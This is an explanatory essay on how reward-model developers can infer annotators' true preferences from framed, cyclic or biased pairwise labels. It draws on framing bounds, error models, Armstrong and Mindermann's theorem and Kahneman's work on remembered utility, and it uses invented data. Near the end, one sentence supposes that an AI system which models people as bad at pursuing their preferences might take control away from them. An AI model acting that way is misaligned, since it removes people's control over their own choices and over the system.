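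An assumption about distortion can overturn even a consistent choice. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who reports the ranking *c*-*b*-*a*-*d* on one occasion and *d*-*b*-*a*-*c* on another. Both reports put *b* above *a*. But suppose that anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them. Then the only true rankings that fit both reports are *c*-*a*-*b*-*d* and *d*-*a*-*b*-*c*, which put *a* above *b*. If the true ranking is *c*-*a*-*b*-*d*, the first report swaps the middle two options and the second reverses the whole ranking. The unambiguous choice relation would favour *b*, so it is reliable only if people don't make mistakes like these.

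### Estimating how many people follow the frame

Developers often have only one label from each annotator for a given pair. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what such data reveal under four assumptions:

1. **Frame separability:** a person's preference doesn't depend on the frame.
2. **Frame exogeneity:** the frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose in either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
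3. **The consistency principle:** anyone who would make the same choice in both frames prefers what they choose.
4. **Frame monotonicity:** if the frame affects people's choices, it pushes them all in the same direction.

In the invented data, the "keep" frame favours C. Under monotonicity, the 35% who choose C in the "discard" frame would also choose it in the "keep" frame, so they prefer C. The 30% who choose A in the "keep" frame would also choose it in the "discard" frame, so they prefer A. The remaining 35% choose differently depending on the frame.

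Let $f$ be the unknown share of frame-followers who prefer C. The share of all annotators who prefer C is then

$$0.35 + 0.35f,$$

which lies between 35% and 70%. Among the consistent annotators, $0.35/0.65$, or about 54%, prefer C. If frame-followers have the same preferences as everyone else, 54% is also the figure for the whole group. An even mixture of the two frames gives 52.5% instead, because the frame-followers add equal numbers of labels to each side and pull the average towards 50%.

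Frame-followers may well have different preferences, though. Goldin and Reck studied a large US employer that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 49% before the change and 86% after it. By their method, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of these preferred to join. But groups with more consistent choosers also had a stronger preference for joining, which suggests that the frame-followers were less keen to join.

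Goldin and Reck estimated the frame-followers' preferences in two ways. Adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, they found that 71% of frame-followers preferred to join. A model in which people accept the default when they have little at stake gave 56%. For all employees, the two estimates were 75% and 69%, both clear majorities for joining. The invented comparison is much closer. If people who prefer C are more likely to be consistent, the share who prefer C is between 35% and 54%, so C may or may not have a majority. If they are less likely to be consistent, the share is between 54% and 70%, so C has a majority.

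Another approach is to change how easily the frame influences people without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck call this a decision quality instrument, and time pressure is one of their examples. Suppose the developer gives a random half of annotators more time and, in this invented extension, C's share becomes 60% in the "keep" frame and 40% in the "discard" frame:

| Invented data | Normal time | Extra time |
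|---|---|---|
| Consistently prefer C | 35% | 40% |
| Consistently prefer A | 30% | 40% |
| Follow the frame | 35% | 20% |

Extra time makes another 15% of annotators consistent, and only a third of them prefer C. The bounds on the share who prefer C narrow to 40% and 60%. If a third of the remaining frame-followers also prefer C, the total is 47% of all annotators, so the estimate now favours A.

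### When the assumptions fail

The bounds on the share who prefer C depend heavily on monotonicity. Without it, some annotators might go against the frame, keeping A in the "keep" frame and C in the "discard" frame, and Goldin and Reck's method would count them as consistent. Allowing for them widens the bounds from 35–70% to 5–100%.

Without monotonicity, the share of annotators who prefer each option is uncertain even when the percentages are the same in both frames. In the invented data, 60% choose A over B in both frames. Under monotonicity, nobody's choice on this pair depends on the frame, so exactly 60% prefer A. Without it, up to 40% of annotators could switch from A to B while another 40% switch from B to A, so the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people may prefer one option even though most choose the other in every frame.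 A developer can check for opposite switches by showing some annotators both frames, as in the earlier test for framing effects.

The consistency principle can fail too. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who are biased towards immediate rewards and choose too impatiently regardless of the default. Similarly, an annotator might mistakenly prefer C in both frames because it oversells. That annotator would count among the 35% who consistently prefer C, and comparing the frames would not reveal the mistake. Correcting it requires an explicit model of the bias.

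### The same labels, different verdicts

The table shows what each approach implies about A and C.

| Approach (invented data) | Added assumption | Share who prefer C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | Pairwise choices that hold in both frames are evidence of preference | 35% prefer C, 30% prefer A, no verdict for 35% | None |
| Bounds without monotonicity | Consistent choices reveal preferences | 5–100% | Unknown |
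| Bounds with monotonicity | The frame also pushes only one way | 35–70% | Unknown |
| Extrapolation | Frame-followers resemble the others | 54% | C |
| "Discard" frame is authoritative | Only "keep" distorts choices | 35% | A |
| "Keep" frame is authoritative | Only "discard" distorts choices | 70% | C |

The first row gives exact shares because it assumes either that nobody goes against the frame or that the developer has seen each annotator's choice in both frames.

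These approaches all try to identify true preference from the same labels. Their definite verdicts come from the assumptions they add, so a developer should report the assumption along with the result.

A majority for C also doesn't guarantee that C gets the highest Borda score. At 54%, as in some of the earlier mixtures of frames, the majorities form a cycle and A still has the highest score. Removing a framing effect doesn't necessarily remove intransitivity.

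### What could make a frame authoritative

Better information is the most convincing reason to trust one frame over another. Bernheim and Rangel describe a person who chooses one option when someone explains the alternatives aloud, but another when part of the explanation is in writing. If the room was dark, the first choice is the better guide because the person may not have been able to read the written part. They would also disregard the choices of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. In their framework, a mistake is a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect.

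*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes a branch of empirical economics that relies on similar knowledge. The analyst observes which choices are optimal and uses them to interpret the others. A developer could get some of this knowledge by putting a false claim in C and asking annotators afterwards whether they noticed it. If far more annotators notice it in the "discard" frame, the developer has good reason to trust that frame on questions of accuracy. The test wouldn't show which frame is better for judging tone.

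More attention is a related reason. In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of a choice are

$$\eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a person would see after full deliberation, $\beta$ is how much attention they pay to it, and $\eta$ is a push from defaults, order or salience. An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good, or that annotators missed an important difference.

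The log-odds of choosing C over A are 0.85 in the "keep" frame and −0.62 in the "discard" frame. If annotators are equally attentive in both frames and the frames push equally hard in opposite directions, $\beta\Delta$ is 0.11, which slightly favours C. If instead the "discard" frame doesn't push annotators either way and "keep" annotators ignore the content, A is better. Xing proves that comparisons alone generally can't separate value, attention and defaults, so the developer needs other evidence of attention. The model also takes as given what people should attend to. Xing defines the target as "the evaluation the principal wants the human to apply", and here the principal is the developer.

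The developer could instead show annotators their two conflicting choices and ask which they stand by. This is attractive because the annotators make the final decision, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that this decision is just another choice, made under its own conditions. Choices alone can't justify giving it special authority, and asking people to choose again at a higher level leads to a regress.

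A person may prefer one option a day in advance and another when the moment comes. Reflecting in advance may protect them from temptation or make them underestimate a need they will feel later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats the choice between these perspectives as a central question for AI systems whose users' preferences change.

An annotator's reason for standing by a choice can be better evidence than the choice. An annotator who says "I missed the false claim when I kept C" is reporting a failure to process information, and Bernheim and Rangel accept such a statement as grounds for disregarding the original choice. "I prefer my second answer" is much weaker evidence, since the annotator may just remember that answer better.

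Two other criteria, simplicity and frequency, are less convincing. Comparing two answers at a time is simple but can still produce cycles. On frequency, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) notes that current practice is to ask annotators which response is better, not which is worse, and suggests that this may make reward models less sensitive to harmful content. Bernheim and Rangel warn that a rare condition may be the one in which people choose well, so the popularity of "which is better?" is a poor reason to give the "keep" frame authority.

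### Whose values decide

Critics object that a developer can use the choice of frame to bring in their own values. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether people's "true" values correspond to anything real, and whether someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. In the invented example, a company that earns a commission on sales could easily argue that "discard" makes people too negative, and train its model to oversell in the name of removing bias. A company worried about complaints could use the same justification, arguing that "keep" makes people too generous.

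*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* makes a more basic objection, similar to Sugden's doubt that there is always a true preference to find. It argues that correcting choices in this way assumes that each person contains an inner rational agent, and that this assumption is psychologically and philosophically problematic.

These objections apply more strongly to some corrections than to others. A developer who disregards a label because the annotator missed a false claim has to assume little more than that the annotator wanted accurate advice. But if the reason is that the annotator found a warm answer appealing, the developer needs a view about how much warmth should matter, and should defend that view as a value judgement.

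Bernheim and Rangel want evaluators to state which situations they exclude, justify the exclusions with evidence about how people processed the information, and check how the conclusions change when they include those situations. A developer can also commit to an exclusion rule before seeing which answer it favours. Even if the developer uses every label, the mix of frames determines which answer wins.

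### Using the bounds in training

Goldin and Reck apply their bounds to pension enrolment. A developer could adapt the bounds to reward models by abstaining on uncertain comparisons or by training on intervals.

To abstain, the developer removes any pair whose bounds include 50%. With monotonicity, this removes A against C and leaves the other two pairs at 60% each. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two pairs predicts that only 31% prefer C to A, below the lower bound of 35%. When the developer abstains on a comparison, the model's assumption of a single ranking therefore determines the prediction.

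If every annotator has labelled the pair in both frames, the developer could instead remove those whose choice changes with the frame. The remaining annotators prefer C by 54% to 46%. Removing the others is reasonable if they have no preference worth counting, a position that Goldin and Reck mention. If they do have preferences, the developer has ignored the preferences of a third of the group.

Training on an interval keeps more of the information. The bounds of 35% and 70% correspond to score gaps of

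$$-0.62 \le r(C)-r(A) \le 0.85.$$

The loss for this pair can be zero inside the interval and increase outside it, for example by the KL divergence from the nearest bound. The loss for the other two pairs stays the same. If all three pairs have equal weight, the best scores are about 0.343 for A, 0 for B and −0.343 for C. The "discard" frame alone produces the same scores. The other two comparisons push A's score above C's until the penalty for crossing the lower bound balances them, so A wins even though the interval favours neither answer.

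A developer who wants to preserve the uncertainty should keep the interval separate from the score and use it when choosing an answer. One cautious rule is to pick the answer whose worst possible result against any rival is highest. A might win only 30% of annotators against C under one frame, and C might win only 35% against A under another. B's worst result is 40%, against A, so the rule selects B, the balanced answer. This is also a value judgement, since it puts avoiding a heavy defeat ahead of winning the most comparisons, but it doesn't require the developer to decide which frame is right.

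## True preference by modelling the annotator's mistakes

A developer who does not want to decide which frames count can keep all the labels and model the annotators' mistakes. The developer assumes that true scores exist, specifies how annotators' choices depart from them, and then infers the scores from the observed choices.

### Choice as preference passed through error

Let $r$ be the true scores and $c$ the circumstances of a comparison, such as the frame or the time available. An error model $M$ turns these into the chance that an annotator chooses $y$ over $y'$:

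$$P(y \succ y' \mid c) = M(r;\, y, y', c).$$

If the developer knows $M$, and different preferences would lead to different choices, the choices determine the preferences. The Bradley-Terry model is a simple case, in which annotators make random mistakes, mostly when two responses are close in value, but have no consistent bias towards one kind of response.

Some systematic errors are also easy to correct. Suppose, in another invented example, that annotators who see two copies of the same answer choose the left-hand copy 60% of the time. Being on the left then adds 0.41 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. If annotators choose answer X 70% of the time when it is on the left, its log-odds are 0.85. Subtracting 0.41 leaves 0.44, so they would choose X about 61% of the time if position had no effect.

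This correction assumes that position affects every pair equally and that nobody has a good reason to prefer the left-hand copy. Hardly anyone would dispute the second assumption. Most errors are harder to isolate, because the developer can't construct a comparison where the right answer is obviously "no preference".

### How a fixed ranking can produce cycles

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, model people who have a single ranking but don't use all of it in every comparison. When two items differ sharply on a few features, people compare them on those features and ignore the rest. Each item $i$ has a known value $x_{ik}$ on feature $k$, and each feature has a fixed weight $w_k$. The log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

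$$\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk}),$$

where $\tau(i,j)$ is the set of features that stand out for that pair. The true ranking uses the same weights but adds up all the features. In one version, $\tau$ contains the $t$ features on which the two items differ most.

This model can reproduce the cycle in the invented "keep" data. Suppose the three answers have these invented ratings out of 10:

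| Answer | Accuracy | Balance | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 9 |

If annotators notice only the biggest difference, accuracy decides A against B, balance decides B against C, and warmth decides A against C. We can therefore calculate one weight from each comparison. For example, a 5-point lead on accuracy produces log-odds of 0.405, so accuracy has a weight of 0.081 per point. These weights reproduce all three percentages exactly. Adding up all the weighted features puts B first, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit to the same choices put C first.

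The result depends on how many features the developer thinks annotators notice:

| Features noticed (invented) | Weights: accuracy, balance, warmth | Scores: A, B, C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.081, 0.081, 0.106 | 1.40, 1.66, 1.52 | B-C-A |
| Two | 0.553, 0.553, 0.590 | 9.43, 10.69, 9.18 | B-A-C |

Both versions fit the choices perfectly, but the order of A and C differs between them. No number of extra labels on these three pairs would show which version is right, and Bower and Balzano assume that the developer already knows which features stand out for each pair. B comes first in both versions, so that conclusion is safer than the order of A and C.

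If the assumption holds, the developer can fit the model by logistic regression on the feature differences, with the ignored features set to zero. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. (Makhijani and Ugander's result about models of cycles doesn't apply, because the items share one set of weights.) The developer can recover every weight if the differences that people notice vary enough across pairs. If balance never stood out, for instance, the choices would contain no information about its weight. The model can also score new items from their features.

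Bower and Balzano illustrate the idea with a study in which people judged which of two US legislative districts was more compact. Everyone chose district A over B, and 67% chose B over C, but only 70% chose A over C. If a single score determined the choices, people should have chosen A over C at least as reliably as they chose A over B. Bower and Balzano suggest that A's irregular outline stood out against both of the others, whereas B and C looked alike, so people considered every feature. However, these choices don't form a cycle, and a district's shape is much easier to measure than a chatbot's warmth.

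### Giving suspect labels less weight

Instead of modelling what annotators notice, a developer can estimate which labels to distrust. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y)-r(y'))\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a rationality parameter, not the penalty strength from earlier sections. At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ rises they choose the better response more reliably. Developers normally use one value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues let it vary, and use an AI judge to estimate the chance $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. They then set

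$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which a label becomes suspect and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. With invented settings of $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

The judge assesses both the question and the response that the annotator chose. For example, the Linda problem describes a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who avoids this mistake keeps a high $\beta$, so the developer doesn't lose the most useful labels on difficult questions.

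It is easy to work out when the correction changes the ranking of a pair. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators choose the biased response. Their labels get $\beta_b$, and the labels for the unbiased response get $\beta_u$. When the scores are equal, the two groups pull in opposite directions with strengths $p\beta_b$ and $(1-p)\beta_u$. The unbiased response therefore ends up with the higher score only if

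$$\frac{\beta_u}{\beta_b} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The ratio must be above 3 to reverse a three-quarters majority for the biased response, and above 2.3 to reverse the 70% preference for C over A in the invented "keep" frame. A single $\beta$ can't reverse any majority, because it affects both groups equally.

Horter and colleagues describe the method as a way of reweighting observations. It is closer to that than to inverting a model of choice, because $\beta$ depends on which response the annotator picked, so the probabilities of the two possible choices no longer add up to 1.

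They tested it on BRU (205 questions) and CogBias (about 29,000), two sets of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. For each question, they paired a correct or less biased response with a biased one. They then simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased response, trained a reward model on the simulated labels, and used it to fine-tune a language model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model answered CogBias questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, it scored 42.4%.

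| Simulated labels, biased to correct | Fixed $\beta$ of 1 | Varying $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased labels for every correct one, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for the fixed values. BRU's test set had only 21 questions, and the 8.3-point gain over the original model was not statistically significant. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The fine-tuning had no significant effect on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

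These large effects don't show that the method recovers people's preferences. When the simulated labels split evenly, they contain no information about which response is better, yet accuracy rises to 82.7%. That information must come from the judge and the labelled examples used to adjust it. With three biased labels for every correct one, most labels favour the worse response. Fixed and random values of $\beta$ are therefore weak baselines, and a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would be a more demanding one.

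### When the judge is wrong

On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased response in 82.2% of pairs. When it picks the wrong response, it lowers the weight of correct labels and makes the original bias worse.

Horter and colleagues examined this by adding random noise to the judge's ratings, which lowered its accuracy from 83% to 57%. They divided how far $\beta$ favoured the correct label when the judge was right by how far it favoured the biased label when the judge was wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, so the average correction still helped more than the average error hurt. But the test recalculated $\beta$ without retraining the models, and an average advantage isn't enough to outweigh a 3-to-1 majority.

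Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not reduce performance further, but performance with fixed $\beta$ was already close to zero and could not have fallen much.

Random noise is also a mild kind of error. AI judges learn from human writing and can pick up human biases. If annotators and the judge were both convinced by an answer that oversells, the judge would leave those labels at full weight. And no law of probability settles a choice between a warm answer and a blunt one, as it does for the Linda problem.

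### Why choices can't identify the error model

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, for what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and includes every bias. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

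Their theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. For any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. So even someone who could predict a person's behaviour perfectly in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

A planner that ignores what the person wants may seem like a trick, but a more ordinary explanation has the same problem. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

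$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A person who wants $R$ and pursues it fairly well behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and fails in the same systematic way. The invented "discard" data show this with a rationality parameter of 1 or −1:

| Pair (invented data) | Annotators' choices | A 0.343, B 0, C −0.343; $\beta=1$ | A −0.343, B 0, C 0.343; $\beta=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 58% | 58% |
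| B over C | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| A over C | 65% | 67% | 67% |

The scores in the last column rank the answers C-B-A, on the assumption that annotators tend to pick the worse answer. Both explanations give the same predictions, so we can't use accuracy on held-out comparisons to choose between them.

Few people would believe the last column, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which both explanations are plausible. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she is ahead, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. These two aims are opposites. Similarly, an annotator who chooses answer C may value warmth and know that C's claims are exaggerated, or may value accuracy and believe the claims.

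*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with physics. If two theories always make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The choice does matter for reward models, because their scores are used to train another model, and opposite scores train it to give opposite answers.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

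- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter. Reversing the preferences in a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't choose between the original and the reversed version either.

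Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must specify the size of every bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

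Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, and neither does requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That requirement excludes the three explanations above, but other explanations can divide the complexity in whatever proportion is required.

### Where the missing assumptions can come from

The theorem is compatible with knowing what annotators want. People judge one another's preferences all the time, and Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, rejects reading the theorem as radical scepticism. The theorem shows that these judgements rely on normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation can't fully supply. One such assumption, that annotators usually prefer what they choose, is enough to reject the last column of the table above.

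A developer can provide such assumptions by labelling some examples as preferences and others as biases. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, an algorithm can learn the distinction from a few labels and then learn much more from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the algorithm treats a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in defining the categories.

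Experiments by Horter and colleagues offer some support for both scenarios. Their AI judge had learned enough from human writing to recognise most of the biases. But for some types of bias it systematically picked the wrong response as the biased one, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse these errors. In those cases the judge could detect a difference between the responses but could not identify which one contained the mistake, much as in the theorem.

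Another proposal is to collect several kinds of feedback. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both, any difference between them must come from bias. For example, annotators might choose C but disapprove of a chatbot that oversells. The comparison shows that at least one of the two judgements is biased, but not which. It also misses any bias that affects both. Martin expects that developers would still need labelled examples, though perhaps fewer.

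Information about how a person reached a choice can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the algorithm in Alice's head. If it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they look good, she wants the money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour and calls when they look bad, she wants Bob to win. This only works if we know what each part of the algorithm represents, which is difficult to establish for a brain. A more modest option for developers is to ask annotators about their reasoning, such as whether they believed C's claims.

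However, people's accounts of their own rationality are not a neutral guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Question order can also affect how people describe their values.

### When is an influence a bias, and when is it a taste?

Armstrong hopes that people's assumptions mostly agree. *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which one detail changes what people will pay for chocolate. The table's last column adds comparable differences between two chatbot answers.

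| Detail that affects the price | Would people call the effect a bias? | Comparable difference between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers have just thought about two digits of their social security number | Almost everyone would | Position on the screen |
| The vendor is very rude | People would disagree | Warmth of tone |
| The chocolate tastes disgusting | Almost nobody would | Accuracy |

All three details can have the same effect on the data, such as lowering the average price by a dollar. In an error model, each would appear as an extra term in the log-odds. The developer has to decide whether to subtract that term as a bias or keep it as part of the preference, because the answer can't be inferred from the choices.

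Almost nobody would object if a developer removed the effect of screen position, but the invented ranking of A and C depends on warmth, which people disagree about. Armstrong also thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, so an algorithm can't rely on biases looking different from preferences.

This makes error models easy to abuse, because a developer could use corrections to suppress inconvenient feedback, as with the choice of frames, and a varying $\beta$ would make this hard to notice. Suppose a developer's judge tends to class complaints about the company's products as negativity bias. The complaints stay in the dataset, but with a $\beta$ of 0.05 they have almost no influence. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This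 is a good defence for the Linda problem, but it doesn't extend to tone or politics.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme danger. If an AI system models people as bad at pursuing their own preferences, it may satisfy those preferences best by taking control away from them.

### Is there a rational agent inside the annotator?

The theorem does not rule out a true preference that is merely hard to find. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* challenges this possibility with its inner-agent objection. "Preference purification" is the paper's name for correcting choices by modelling mistakes.

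Its main example concerns Joe, who visits a cafeteria and picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is a hypothetical person with Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but these facts may not determine how to weigh one against the other. If they don't, he makes no reasoning error by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front. So removing Joe's mistakes may not remove the effect of the display.

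SuperReasoner could adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but he would have to make it up. It would be odd to call an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking Joe's true preference.

The objection applies to the model of salient features. Bower and Balzano assume that someone who ranked all the answers at once would use every feature, each with a fixed weight. They make the same point about a similar economic model, in which a "rational" consumer has constant weights that salience distorts. A person who considers accuracy, balance and warmth together might have no settled view of how much each matters. The fitted weights would still predict their choices, but the developer would have constructed the ranking.

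According to the paper, some corrections are reasonable. If energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, we can fairly assume that customers want to pay less, even when a complicated tariff leads them to pay more. Paying more counts as a mistake because price ranks the options objectively, but there is no obvious equivalent ranking for cake and fruit.

Defenders reply that purification needs no inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge. He thinks she would clearly prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise, but maintain that his example makes sense only if there is an inner agent.

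Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, tries to break this deadlock by defining rationality as a relation between attitudes, not as a mental process. A person's purified preferences are those of a fully consistent version of them who is otherwise as similar to them as possible. The woman in Hausman's example intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, but she intends to choose cake. Changing that last intention makes her consistent. This definition doesn't require any part of her mind to have already worked out the answer.

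This convincingly answers the psychological objection, but the woman would also be consistent if she stopped caring about her health and kept choosing cake. That also changes one attitude, so we may not be able to choose between the two versions by similarity alone.

The problem is particularly clear for cycles. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking:

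| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A over B | B-C-A |
| B over C | C-A-B |
| C over A | A-B-C |

Each answer comes first in one of the rankings, and each ranking requires one change. Beck's account assumes that people accept the demand for consistency, but an annotator who finds the cycle reasonable, as Temkin's view allows, may reject it.

Beck would use outside evidence to break such ties. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, not as what makes it good. In Hausman's example, the general fact that health is good for people favours the version of the woman who chooses fruit. Beck gives this evidence less weight than a consistent person's own preferences, so it wouldn't override someone who knowingly and consistently preferred cake. For the annotator with a cycle, evidence that buyers who follow overselling advice end up worse off would favour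 A-B-C, which puts C last. But the annotator's preferences are equally close to all three rankings, so the choice between them would then depend on how the buyers fared.

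## Experienced utility and feedback given after the consequences

A developer who wants to know how buyers fared needs a rule for combining several days of reports into one score. In the invented data, each of the three answers ranks first under some plausible rule.

### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues build their measure from instant utility, which people can report as they go by moving a sliding knob or answering a beeper. The scale needs a neutral point at zero, where the experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They then set conditions for the total utility of an episode:

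1. Adding a neutral period doesn't change the total.
2. Improving any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.
4. The order of two totals stays the same if both episodes improve by the same amount for the same length of time.

It follows that the total is a sum over time. A simplified version of the proof divides an episode into at least three equal periods, with instant utilities $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

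1. By the third condition, if two episodes share a part, that part makes no difference to which is better. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman (1968) then allows us to write the total as $V_1(x_1)+\dots+V_n(x_n)$, provided that it changes smoothly with the ratings.
2. By the first condition, one period at level $x$ among neutral periods is worth the same wherever it comes. All the $V$s are therefore one function $v$, with $v(0)=0$.
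3. By the second condition, $v$ never decreases. Making the periods shorter and shorter turns the sum into $\int v(u(t))\,dt$, where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$.
4. Now take two copies of an episode with one period at $x$ and one neutral period. Raise the neutral period by $\varepsilon$ in one copy and the other period by $\varepsilon$ in the other. By the fourth condition the copies remain equally good, so $v(x)+v(\varepsilon)=v(x+\varepsilon)$. A function that never decreases can satisfy this only if it is a straight line, so the total is $\int u(t)\,dt$.

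For the invented ratings, this gives 22 for A, 28 for B and 16 for C.

The fourth condition requires equal steps on the scale to mean equal differences in experience. A developer who doubts this can use a curved $v$, but B's lead over A is hard to overturn. A has one day at 8, two at 4 and one at 6, while B has a 7 on each of those days. A would come out ahead only if the step from 7 to 8 were worth more than two drops from 7 to 4 and one from 7 to 6 combined.

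The neutral point matters when episodes differ in length. If 5 is neutral on the scale in the invented table, C's first day is worth +4 and its four days together are worth −4, so the three later days did harm even though they raised the raw total from 9 to 16. When episodes are equally long, as A, B and C are, subtracting 5 from every rating leaves their order unchanged.

### How memory departs from the total

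Asking one question at the end is easier than collecting reports throughout, but the answer may not match their total. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993) with 32 male students and a tub of cold water.

In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first. Afterwards, each student had to repeat one of the trials and could choose which. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, even though it included all the discomfort of the short one and added more.

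The students also reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Twenty-one of them reported a drop of at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average, and 17 of these chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, five chose it. In a repeat of the experiment without the running reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

These results fit a simple rule that people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense and last moments, and largely ignore its length. For the 21 students who felt an improvement, the rule gives about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose, and one said afterwards that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

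Kahneman and colleagues describe the same pattern in a study of colonoscopy patients in Toronto, who rated their discomfort every 60 seconds. The patients' later ratings of the whole procedure correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the procedure's length. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the procedure as less bad.

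These episodes were short, people had little to do in them, and none mixed pleasant with unpleasant moments. Four days with a disappointing purchase differ in all three ways, so the peak-end rule is only a guess about how the buyers in the invented example would remember those days.

| Rule (invented data) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day only | 4 | 7 | 9 | C |
| Total of four days | 22 | 28 | 16 | B |
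| Average of peak and end | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | A |

A developer who surveys users on the first day will train the model to oversell, while one who surveys them only once, on the fourth day, will probably favour the blunt answer. Only the daily reports would lead a developer to favour the balanced answer.

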